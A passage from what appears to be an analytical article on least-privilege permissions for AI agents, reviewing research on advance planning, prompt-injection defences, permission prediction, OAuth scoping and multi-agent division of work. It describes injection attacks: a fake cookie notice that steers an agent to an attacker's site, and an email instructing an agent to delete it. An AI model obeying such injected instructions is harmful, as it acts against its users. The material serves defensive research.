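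| Operating system | 3 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 11 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 2 of 4 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| VLC (video) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| VS Code (programming) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 9 | 11 of 12 |
| **All, five attempts** | **65.0%** | **63.2%** | **56.9%** |
| **All, one attempt** | **41.7%** | **28.9%** | **28.4%** |

According to the paper's abstract, the design retains "up to 57%" of frontier models' performance, which is Claude's figure with five attempts. With one attempt, that figure falls by half. Five attempts are harmless on a test machine, but on a live system a failed attempt may already have sent an email or changed a file. Someone also has to identify which attempt succeeded.

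In another respect, the comparison is too harsh on advance planning. It includes only tasks that the ordinary agent had just solved, and a second run of that agent would probably fail some of them. It also leaves out any tasks that only the planned version could solve. UI-TARS provides a fairer comparison, because Foerster and colleagues ran its planned version on all 339 tasks that a program could check. It solved 51 in one attempt, which is 85 per cent of the 60 that the ordinary agent had solved. The abstract's improvement of "up to 19%" for small models compares three planned attempts with one ordinary attempt. A separate frontier model also wrote the programs for the planned version.

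The ordinary agents did not perform at their best either, because Foerster and colleagues limited them to 15 steps to save time and money. Claude scored 37.7 per cent, well below its published score of 58.1 per cent with 50 steps.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. On 17 tasks with five attempts each, GPT-5's plans solved 12, Grok-4's solved 10, and the plans of the seven other models each solved four to six. The weaker planners often left out instructions for unexpected screens. These models are now old, and newer ones may write plans that cover more of those screens.

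Planning in advance used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent on those 17 tasks. Output tokens, which providers usually charge more for, rose about 35-fold, mostly because the planner wrote long programs. Fides, a related design in which the planner writes one step at a time without seeing the results, used 29.6 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent because the planner had to process the history again at every step.

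### What the branches show

Foerster and colleagues also analysed the programs. The middle column below describes desktop plans written without the instructions to observe, verify and act.

| Average per plan | Office tasks | Desktop, basic instructions | Desktop, special instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
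| **What the branch conditions depend on** | | | |
| Something observed, such as a button's position | 14.4% | 88.4% | 40.5% |
| A test of a guess about the current state | 6.3% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| Whether an action worked | 0.0% | 4.5% | 27.2% |
| Only the program's own values | 79.4% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

It would be a mistake to read the 40.5 per cent as the share of desktop work that nobody can foresee. The planner wrote every one of those branches in advance, so it had foreseen the possibility and only the answer was missing. The figure also leaves out guesses about the screen and checks on whether a click worked, which depend on the state of the computer too. Together, these categories make up about 91 per cent of desktop branch conditions. (The office column is less certain, because another count in the same analysis has about half of office branches depending on a model's output.)

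The percentages also depend on the instructions given to the planner. With basic instructions, 88.4 per cent of branch conditions on the same desktop tasks depended directly on an observation. With the special instructions, the planner added other kinds of check, which lowered that share. The special instructions also raised success within three attempts from 18.3 to 58.3 per cent on the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone.

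However, Foerster and colleagues developed the instructions after studying which plans had succeeded on OSWorld, and they included advice on common obstacles such as cookie notices. A company could learn the same way from work it repeats every week, but it would have fewer past plans to study for a new kind of job.

More branches also mean more access. If a plan has possible routes with needed sets *N*₁, *N*₂, …, *N*ₖ, then permissions fixed at the start must cover all of them:

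*G* = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₖ

A single run uses only one of these sets, and everything else in *G* is excess. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about half the steps in a desktop plan are fallbacks that don't run. Many fallbacks repeat the same few operations, so less than half of the permissions may be excess. But a desktop agent's permission to click is broad, since it lets the agent press any button the user could.

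This allows an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to find and accept a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. The attacker supplied a false target for that step without adding any steps to the plan.

### Planning with a complete list of operations

Advance planning can beat step-by-step work when the planner knows exactly which operations exist. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes and tests its program before it touches a live website. Baya uses handwritten documentation of each site's operations, including what must happen before each one and which errors it can return. It completed 77.8 per cent of 581 web tasks. An agent that chose each step after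 seeing the result of the previous one completed 66.7 per cent with the same documentation and 55.1 per cent with only a browser.

The gap may not come entirely from planning. Baya runs in a coding harness that lets it test its program, while the step-by-step agent had a simple loop and a limit of 30 steps. Baya was also slower, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the step-by-step agent. But another study suggests that fixed plans can be an advantage. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports more consistent results on difficult web tasks with fixed plans than with plans that a single agent revised as it went, because the revising agents often repeated actions or lost track of their progress.

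Much of the foresight came from Chow and colleagues' preparation. They looked for functions that the tasks needed but the sites' programming interfaces lacked, and added them. One discussion forum had only 16 documented operations, enough for a third of its tasks. If a needed operation is missing from the list, Baya can't add it during the job.

Even with this preparation, the first program sometimes fails, for example when a site's documentation calls a quantity optional but the site rejects requests without one. Baya can then rewrite its program up to three times, using an error message that contains no text from the site's users. This makes Baya less strict than CaMeL's single plan, but the planner still never reads the pages' content.

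### Tasks that change as they unfold

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test defences on work that a fixed plan handles badly. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and take an average of 7.1 steps across about three applications. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and contains at least one helpful instruction that the agent discovers while working. For example, a shop may email a one-time code before it accepts an order, or a code repository may reject an update until the agent has downloaded somebody else's changes.

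They tested ten defences against prompt injection. The table covers four that restrict the agent's steps or tools. It shows the tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the last column shows how often attacks succeeded in separate tests.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL: fixes every step | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
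| Tool Filter: chooses the tools at the start | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Progent: updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT: plans first, then reviews departures | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 0.8% |

CaMeL prevented agents from completing any of the tasks, even with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7 per cent of them without a defence and none with CaMeL. DRIFT reduced the number of completed tasks the least of the four defences, but the reduction was still 44 per cent with GPT-4o and 29 per cent with Gemini.

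Two defences that screen outside text for suspicious instructions also did badly. These three models completed at most 12 per cent of tasks with them, because the defences rejected helpful instructions as well. Reminding the model of the user's request let it keep completing tasks but stopped few attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, came closest to a good compromise. It completed 55.0 per cent of tasks, and 9.0 per cent of attacks succeeded.

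We can't infer from CaMeL's result of zero how much real work a fixed plan would block, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need a change of plan. Hardly any of AgentDojo's tasks need one. The proportion of paid work that needs a change of plan could be anywhere between these extremes.

The zero may also exaggerate how unpredictable these tasks are. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 18 of the same 60 tasks as fully specified by the request, 30 as leaving a parameter open and 12 as leaving an action open. It also notes that CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues ran CaMeL from its published code. Entering an emailed code is a familiar step in online shopping, so a planner with instructions about such routines could include a branch for it. Given how much similar instructions helped on the desktop, CaMeL might then score well above zero.

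Xiang and colleagues argue that branches can't solve the whole problem. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address, which a planner might prepare for. In another, an agent has to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails, and each repair can reveal a new failure. Their examples are invented, but the slow-sending incident that Pinto recorded fits the argument. A program written at the start would have needed a branch for a cause that the agent identified only after six wrong guesses.

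Least privilege also doesn't require foreseeing every step. In one AgentDyn scenario, a user says that John has emailed about updating their GitHub repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. Nobody can plan the steps before reading John's email. But the request already mentions the email and the repository, so someone could limit the agent's access to those without knowing what John wants.

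## Working out permissions from a written task description

If software could read a request like the one about John's email and work out the set *N* of permissions it needs, nobody would have to write a permission list for each job.

Companies could use help defining what an agent may do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, an October 2026 Help Net Security article, reports a survey in which 1,100 IT and security decision-makers named their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter of them. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio explains that "it's hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do". His explanation is not a survey result, and some respondents may have preferred other controls.

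### A classifier that reads the request

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- *Department ceiling.* A fixed table lists every permission that each department's agents may ever hold.
- *Classifier.* A small language model reads the request and estimates, for each permission, how likely the task is to need it. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate.
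- *Forbidden combinations.* Fixed rules remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a page in Confluence, a program for internal documents. The ceiling allows engineering agents 13 tools, and the classifier should cut these to the one that reads Confluence.

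The data are synthetic and come from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). A language model wrote 600 requests as if from staff in six departments of an invented software company. In a separate step, a model read each request alongside the company's policy and chose which of 15 permissions the request needed. An expert reviewed 60 of the requests and agreed with nearly all of the model's choices.

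Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. The table compares it with a simple word-counting method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from October 2025 that was given only six examples.

| Predictor | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 43% | 33% |
| Trained classifier, standard thresholds | 21% | 23% |
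| Trained classifier, loosest thresholds | 16% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Loosening the thresholds reduces one error and increases the other. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10 per cent of tasks could lack a needed permission, and on average at least 90 per cent of the permissions granted had to be needed. No setting of either model met both.

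A missing permission doesn't always ruin a task, because the agent can ask for it. But longer jobs give the classifier more chances to miss one. If a job consisted of five such tasks and the errors were independent, then at a 21 per cent error rate at least one task would lack a permission about 69 per cent of the time (1 − 0.79⁵). The 21 per cent comes from a test of 100 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14 to 30 per cent.

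The security benefit looks large. With each permission weighted by its risk, the department ceiling removed 27.9 per cent of the access that agents would have if each held all 15 permissions, and the full system removed 84.4 per cent. However, these figures include needed permissions that the system wrongly withheld, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent.

The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the case where an attacker gets around the classifier and the rules act on each department's whole ceiling. In that case, the rules removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but they also blocked 6 per cent of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22 per cent in Security and 31 per cent in Data and Analytics. They had no effect on the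 other three departments.

Most of this loss was avoidable. All 28 of the blocked Data and Analytics tasks needed web requests, and none needed to read an uploaded file. But the ceiling allowed both, so the rule against combining them removed web requests. Across the three departments, only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both of the permissions that triggered the rule. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission should let the other 56 through, though Noyan hasn't tested such a rule.

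### What the synthetic requests can't show

No agent carried out any of these 600 tasks. The "needed" permissions are those a model judged necessary after reading the request and the policy, so the experiment measures how well one reader predicts another's answer. The needed permissions can't include any that an agent would discover only by doing the work, such as access to the rounding package in the failing build. Noyan explicitly assumes that a task's scope doesn't grow as the agent works.

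The department ceilings also benefited from hindsight. The first version of the data had 46 cases in which a request needed a permission its department's ceiling didn't allow. Noyan revised the policy and the requests together until only a handful of such cases were left. A real company would discover these gaps when its agents got stuck.

Noyan blames the remaining errors mainly on permissions that are too coarse. Reading the database, for example, is a single permission whether the data are harmless or sensitive, and it accounts for a quarter of the unneeded grants. Splitting it in two would make a wrong grant less dangerous, but it wouldn't help the classifier decide whether a task needs the database at all. The permissions the classifier missed were spread almost evenly across 12 of the 15 types, and it might miss more if it had more to predict.

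### Asking models to write file permissions

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests permission prediction on more realistic work. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 tasks for an agent that types commands on a computer. Before the work starts, a model sees the instruction and the computer's environment and writes a policy listing the files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions. Automatic checks test whether the task can still succeed under the policy and whether an attack can succeed under it.

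*DelegationBench* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the terms sufficiency and tightness for the two qualities that AuthBench scores. A sufficient policy grants every permission the task needs, and a tight policy grants no unnecessary ones.

Even frontier models left out access that the work required and also granted access that was unused or sensitive. Zabolotnii (2026) summarises this result in *Trust Is Not a Score*, saying that the problem isn't simply that models are too cautious or too generous. For example, a model that withholds the compiler a task needs while granting access to a password file has misjudged the task, and telling it to be more generous or more careful would fix only one of those mistakes.

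### Turning an agent's plan into permissions

Predicting permissions is easier if someone first works out which operations the agent will use. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent does this by submitting a plan of the tool calls it intends to make. Ordinary software then finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any new ones.

MiniScope uses the permissions, called scopes, that online services already offer through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. Each scope allows a set of operations. Zhu and colleagues arrange scopes in a hierarchy, where scope *a* sits below scope *b* if *b* allows every operation that *a* allows.

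They don't rely on the scopes' names, which can mislead. Outlook's Mail.ReadWrite permission, for example, doesn't include everything in Mail.Read, despite its name.

Often several scopes allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope therefore solves a small optimisation problem. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the agent receives scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(*s*) depend on how many operations the scope allows. The software minimises

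Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one granted scope covers each planned call. It has to consider the calls together. Suppose the narrowest scope for reading a message allows three operations, the narrowest for sending one allows three different operations, and another scope covers both tasks with five operations in total. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give the agent six operations, whereas the software would choose the scope with five.

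For requests that involved several applications, the calculation raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, not counting the time users took to reply. When GPT-5 chose the scopes instead, the total was 20.5 seconds. Zhu and colleagues also found that proprietary models matched the software's choice only 70 to 83 per cent of the time, while open-source models did so 20 to 34 per cent of the time. The proprietary models usually chose enough access to carry out the plan, but often more than it needed.

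Users have to confirm more of the agent's actions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent that manages a Gmail account, and between 18 and 60 per cent of the requests led to a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. They also measured delay, and argue that MiniScope doesn't hinder ordinary tasks because the agent's calls stay within the permissions granted.

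Even so, one of their examples shows how useful work can be lost. A user asks the agent to reply to the latest email about an event. The first plan only reads the mailbox, so the user approves read access. The email contains an attacker's instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds both the reply and the deletion to its plan. MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete, the user refuses, and the task ends without a reply. Asking about each permission separately might have allowed the agent to send the reply.

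MiniScope shows that once the operations are known, software can choose the permissions better than a language model can. It doesn't show whether the wording of a request determines which permissions are needed, because it starts from a plan that the agent can revise after reading something. The software could also help people who set up agents. Zhu and colleagues used it to check the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six with more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, had permission for 50 operations when its tools needed only 32.

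### Permissions that depend on a value nobody knows yet

An OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money but usually can't limit it to paying $100 to Bob. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that takes such limits from the request. In their main example, a user wants to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is above $1,000. It works as follows:

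1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. On Chase's server, a language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software extracts the conditions for a transfer: the balance must be over $1,000, the recipient must be the Citi card, and the amount must be a quarter of the balance.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure.
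4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase checks the signature, divides 1,200 by 4 and allows the payment.

If the agent tried to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase would ask the user. This is a complete advance plan like CaMeL's, except that the servers use it to check the agent's calls and the agent can work in its own way. Whoever creates the permission needs to know how to calculate the payment from the balance, but not the balance itself.

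Sharma and colleagues' benchmark is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to the one for file permissions. It has 100 tasks, most of them adapted from the office and banking tasks in AgentDojo, and 634 calls that depart from those tasks, for example by changing a payment's recipient. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without a question to the user, and all 100 did after the researchers reworded the tasks. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls and referred them to the user.

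The test checked whether correct calls got through, not how many jobs an agent would finish. The 29 questions only delay the work if the user is available to answer them, but they could stop nearly a third of the tasks if the agent is working overnight.

Somebody had to find the missing information and add it to the task descriptions before PAuth could turn it into permissions. In one original task, the agent has to invite "our new colleague" to the chat application Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with details in a message from Bob. The new version includes her name, her email address and two channels. In another, the agent has to update next month's rent, and the new version includes the new amount, 1,200.

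Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent could do this itself, by reading Bob's message, rewriting the request and asking the user to sign the new version. The agent would then need read access before the main permissions exist. An attacker who can alter the message might also be able to alter the request, so the user has to check the request carefully. Surapani and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker who manipulates a request could obtain broader permissions than the user intended.

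The perfect result on reworded tasks probably won't carry over to long, open-ended work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were favourable because they were mostly unambiguous and self-contained. Only 26 of the 100 needed five or more calls, and PAuth's restricted programming language has no open-ended loops. If a user asks an agent to keep repairing a program until its tests pass, no one can tell from the request how many repairs the agent will make or which files they will change.

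### When there is no single smallest grant

Knowing every operation a task requires may not be enough to decide which permissions to grant. Services offer permissions in bundles, and there may be no bundle that matches the task exactly.

Suppose an agent must read the files of one project, and the company's file store offers only two permissions that would let it:

| Permission | Read this project | Change this project | Read other projects |
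|---|---|---|---|
| Project editor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company reader | Yes | No | Yes |

Written as sets of operations, the task and the two possible grants are:

*N* = {read this project}

*G*₁ = {read this project, change this project}

*G*₂ = {read this project, read other projects}

Both grants are sufficient, since each contains *N*. Neither contains the other, so neither is smaller in the sense that least privilege requires. Counting operations doesn't help, because each grant has one operation that the agent doesn't need.

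The designer has to decide whether a leak or a mistaken edit would matter more. If the agent also reads outside email and can send messages, an attacker might use it to leak every project it can read, which favours the editor permission. If the other projects aren't confidential and a mistaken edit would be expensive, the reader permission is better. The company could also add a permission to read just this project, if whoever runs the file store is willing to create it.

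Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 email, files and user accounts. Xu grouped related operations into tasks and found every smallest sufficient grant for each one. Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of the Graph tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on the type of account access. For tasks built from Google's resources, the figure was 3.2 per cent. (The 33.3 per cent comes from just 24 tasks, while the other two Graph figures, 29.8 and 30.7 per cent, rest on more than 400 each.)

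These rates describe the permission tables, not real work, since nobody observed agents doing the tasks. But the gap between the companies suggests that much depends on how a service divides its permissions. Google's permissions are finer, so a task more often has one clear minimum. Xu points out that a vendor could in principle remove any of these ties by adding a permission covering only the operations that the competing grants share.

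Permissions that are each sufficient for the same task can differ greatly. To read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use a permission that allows 286 operations or one that allows 565. Although the first allows fewer operations, more of them change something (144, compared with 61). In one Microsoft example, two sufficient permissions allow 355 and 11 operations. Microsoft gives both the same privilege level on its four-point scale, so software that chose permissions by that level would treat them as equal.

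MiniScope always returns an answer because it uses a scoring formula to choose among possible grants. A different formula could lead to a different grant, so some of the language models' choices that Zhu and colleagues counted as errors may have been reasonable alternatives. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Xu also tested whether models choose sensibly. Six frontier models saw a mixture of smallest grants and larger ones, and had to pick the one that gave the least extra access. They picked one of the smallest in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 per cent, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. No preference between those risks could justify such a choice, so these really were mistakes. (When agents choose tools during a job, they seem to do worse: according to *Towards Elastic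 Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of cases.)

Requesting access one step at a time doesn't remove ties between grants, because several can be equally small even for a single step. It rarely adds to the excess access, though. In 23,448 simulated Google jobs, always taking the narrowest permission for the next step led to the smallest grant for the whole job at least 98.8 per cent of the time.

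### Which errors a better predictor could remove

Noyan's classifier missed permissions that another model had identified from the request and the policy, and an expert mostly agreed with that model. A better classifier could therefore find more of them from the same information. Claude Haiku 4.5 already missed fewer permissions than the trained classifier, with a similar rate of excess permissions, although the difference was only five tasks. Current models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5 and might do better still.

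PAuth's 29 questions are different because no model, however capable, can learn the new colleague's email address from a request that doesn't contain it. "Fix the failing build" can also leave out information needed to choose the right permissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of requests with this wording need only the repository and the tests, while 20 per cent also need a package from the registry. A predictor must give the same answer to the same words, so however much it is trained, it will either deny registry access to the 20 per cent of jobs that need it or grant it to the 80 per cent that don't.

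A predictor could do better if it were given more than the request, as the models in Yan and colleagues' benchmark are. For the build, even the first error log wouldn't have been enough, because the missing package caused an error only after the agent had fixed two function calls.

How much a description leaves out also depends on how precise the permissions must be. It's clear from the original Slack request that the agent must read messages, invite somebody and add her to channels, but not whom it should invite or which channels it should use. A system with coarse permissions could grant the right ones from this request, but they would also let the agent invite anybody to any channel. Noyan's system predicts permissions at roughly this coarse level while PAuth tries to fix every detail, so their error rates shouldn't be compared. The AgentDyn tasks more often leave a detail open than an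 action, which also suggests that the types of operation are often easier to foresee than their targets.

The description doesn't always specify the steps an agent will take either. Yan and colleagues, whom Xu quotes, write that the sufficient boundary is "not a fixed ground truth determined by the task instruction alone". A permission list based on one agent's steps could therefore block another agent that would have succeeded with different ones.

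A company can instead find out by experiment which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent runs a task with all the requested permissions and then again with one removed. If the result still passes its tests, the agent didn't need that permission, although it may have had to find another route. The company must be able to repeat the task safely and check the result reliably, so the method would suit writing a weekly report but not fixing an outage in a live payment system.

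## Dividing one job among agents with separate access

An agent that does a whole job needs access to everything the job touches. Splitting the work among several agents could reduce the access each one has, because each would need only enough for its own part. Usually, a main agent (the coordinator) splits the job, chooses the tools and files each sub-agent may use, and writes its instructions. This limits access only if the coordinator can tell what each part needs, and it is worth doing only if the finished parts still fit together.

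### The satellite boundary case

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a job that divides well, taken from ClawArena-Team, a benchmark that tests how a main agent creates and manages sub-agents. The main agent must decide whether satellite images, survey measurements and legal papers support a claim that a land boundary has changed. It creates three sub-agents, and the table shows what the model acting as main agent let them use before and after the researchers trained it to grant access more precisely.

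| Sub-agent | Access before training | Access after training |
|---|---|---|
| Image analyst | The whole imagery folder | Two satellite scenes and the file that describes them |
| Survey analyst | The whole survey folder | The satellite-positioning record, the survey table and the mapping standards |
| Legal analyst | The whole documents folder | The legal definition of the boundary |
| Tools for each | Read files, search their text, find files by name | Read files |

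Each sub-agent reports its evidence, and the main agent compares the three reports. The legal analyst can work out what the definition means without seeing a satellite image, so the findings need to be combined only at the end. Somebody had already sorted the files into folders by subject, which also helped. Even before training, no sub-agent could open another's folder.

The trained model completed all five rounds of the job and granted only permissions that the work needed. The untrained model completed four rounds, and only about 60 per cent of the permissions it granted were needed. One extra round in one job could be luck, so the results for the whole benchmark matter more.

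### Training a model to grant less

The training used Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions for a type of work. A skill often states which tools and files each step requires. From each skill, a teacher model wrote a task and a detailed procedure, then carried out the task, using sub-agents for some steps. The same model checked the records of this work in a separate session and accepted 2,871 of the 4,413 records. The researchers removed the procedures before training, so the trained model had to work out the permissions from the task.

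They trained two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family:

| | Larger model, before | Larger model, after | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| Precision of tool grants | 59.9% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
| Precision of file and folder grants | 35.4% | 59.5% | 21.7% | 43.9% |

Precision is the share of granted access that the work needed, or |*G* ∩ *N*| / |*G*| in the earlier notation. It does not count missing access, so a sub-agent that received one of the ten files it needed and nothing else would score 100 per cent. The rise in completed tasks suggests that the trained models did not simply withhold more access.

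Narrower grants probably did not cause most of that rise. In a variant where the teacher had the skill but no detailed procedure, the larger model still achieved most of the improvement, completing 53.5 per cent of tasks, but the precision of its file grants reached only 38.3 per cent. Training on two other sets of agent data, which taught collaboration or tool use but not permissions, raised task completion slightly and made file grants less precise. A model trained only to finish jobs may therefore learn to grant too much access.

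A precise grant can also be dangerous. In a review of a software migration, the untrained model gave a sub-agent the whole services folder and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model named narrower paths but gave the sub-agent a shell, which can run almost any command. The trained model's grant is therefore broader unless the sandbox confines the shell to the named paths.

### What division does to performance

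Measuring what a company loses by dividing a job requires giving the same job to one agent and to a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using six benchmarks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and software combined their answers. In the second, the agents debated. In the third, a coordinator directed three sub-agents and checked their results. The fourth also let the sub-agents message one another. In total, the researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

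Every team had the same tools as the single agent, so the experiment measures the effect of dividing work without restricting any agent's access. The table compares the results of single agents and the coordinator's team, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Coordinator's team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analysts' questions about companies | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
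| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office actions such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The finance work resembles the satellite case. One sub-agent researched regulation and news, another read company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often didn't get far into any of them.

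In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the available materials and a third do the crafting, although the recipe took an instant to find and every agent could see the materials. Teams whose members could not communicate did worst, completing 17.0 per cent of these tasks.

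Dividing a job also takes more work. The coordinator's team averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Dividing the work nearly doubled the success rate on the finance questions but did not improve it on office tasks or software repairs.

The finance gain may partly come from that extra work. Kim and colleagues write that they gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets, but according to their appendix, a single agent could use at most 10 rounds of reasoning, while three sub-agents could use up to 45 between them. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controlled this more tightly by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning about questions that require several linked facts. The single agent did as well or better, unless it had become worse at using the text it was given. The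 tasks were different, so this doesn't overturn the finance result, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole 80.8 per cent gain to dividing the work.

The most robust pattern in the larger study is that teams stop helping once a single agent can already solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. PlanCraft was above that level and the finance benchmark was below it, so some of the contrast between them may come from how well the models already did and not from the order of the steps. Terminal-Bench complicates this explanation, because single agents solved only 34.4 per cent of its tasks and the coordinator's team still did worse. (It and SWE-bench Verified had only 20 tasks each, so their figures are less certain.)

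Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48. These gains fit the pattern, since GPT-5.2 had the best single-agent score and gained least. But the researchers checked their own finding on only one benchmark, and nobody else seems to have replicated it with newer models. If the pattern holds, stronger models will gain less from working in teams. A company would then divide a job mainly for security, and would have to count the extra turns as a drawback of restricting access.

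This overhead grows quickly as agents are added. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns increase roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than triples the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising with team size, so teams of eight did not use the fewest tokens overall.

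### When the parts depend on shared context

The best-known argument against dividing an agent's job is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan's first principle is that agents should share the full record of their work. A sub-agent that receives only a short message doesn't know what other agents have already decided, so it misreads its own part of the job. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

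Floyd recounts Yan's example in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. Two agents were building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. They couldn't see each other's work and went in different directions, and giving both of them the full task did not solve the problem. This is easy to believe, because a description of the game doesn't settle how large the bird is or how fast the scenery moves, so each agent has to choose these details in a way that matches the other's choices.

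Yan's remedy conflicts with separate access. If the image analyst in the satellite case received the legal analyst's full record, it could read the boundary definition there, regardless of its file permissions. An attacker's instruction in one agent's files could also reach the others. Each agent would still have its own permissions to change things, but sharing records would remove much of the separation between what they can read.

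XAGI Labs' *Cognition vs Anthropic* says Anthropic published an account of its multi-agent research system within 24 hours of Cognition's post. Readers treated the account as a reply, but it may not have been written as one. In the passages quoted in Arize's *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, Anthropic recommends teams of agents for valuable work that can proceed in parallel, involves more information than one model can take in at once, or uses many complex tools. It also reports that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. If the tasks are comparable, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

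Kellogg (2025) points out that Anthropic wrote about research, which needs little shared context, while Cognition wrote about code, where the context is inherently shared. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, made a similar distinction between reading and writing, and considers reading easier to run in parallel, according to Plushcap's summary in *how and when to build multi agent systems*. Cognition has since moved closer to this position. eChai Ventures' *AI agents · How Founders Use AI* (2026) reports that Cognition's follow-up post accepts extra agents for research and review, as long as only one agent writes.

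A team with several readers and one writer suits least privilege fairly well. For the failing build, one sub-agent could read the logs and another could look through the registry, each with read access to only that place. But the agent that edits the code would still need permission to change everything the repair touches, and it would have to rely on the other agents' summaries.

### A million steps that somebody knew in advance

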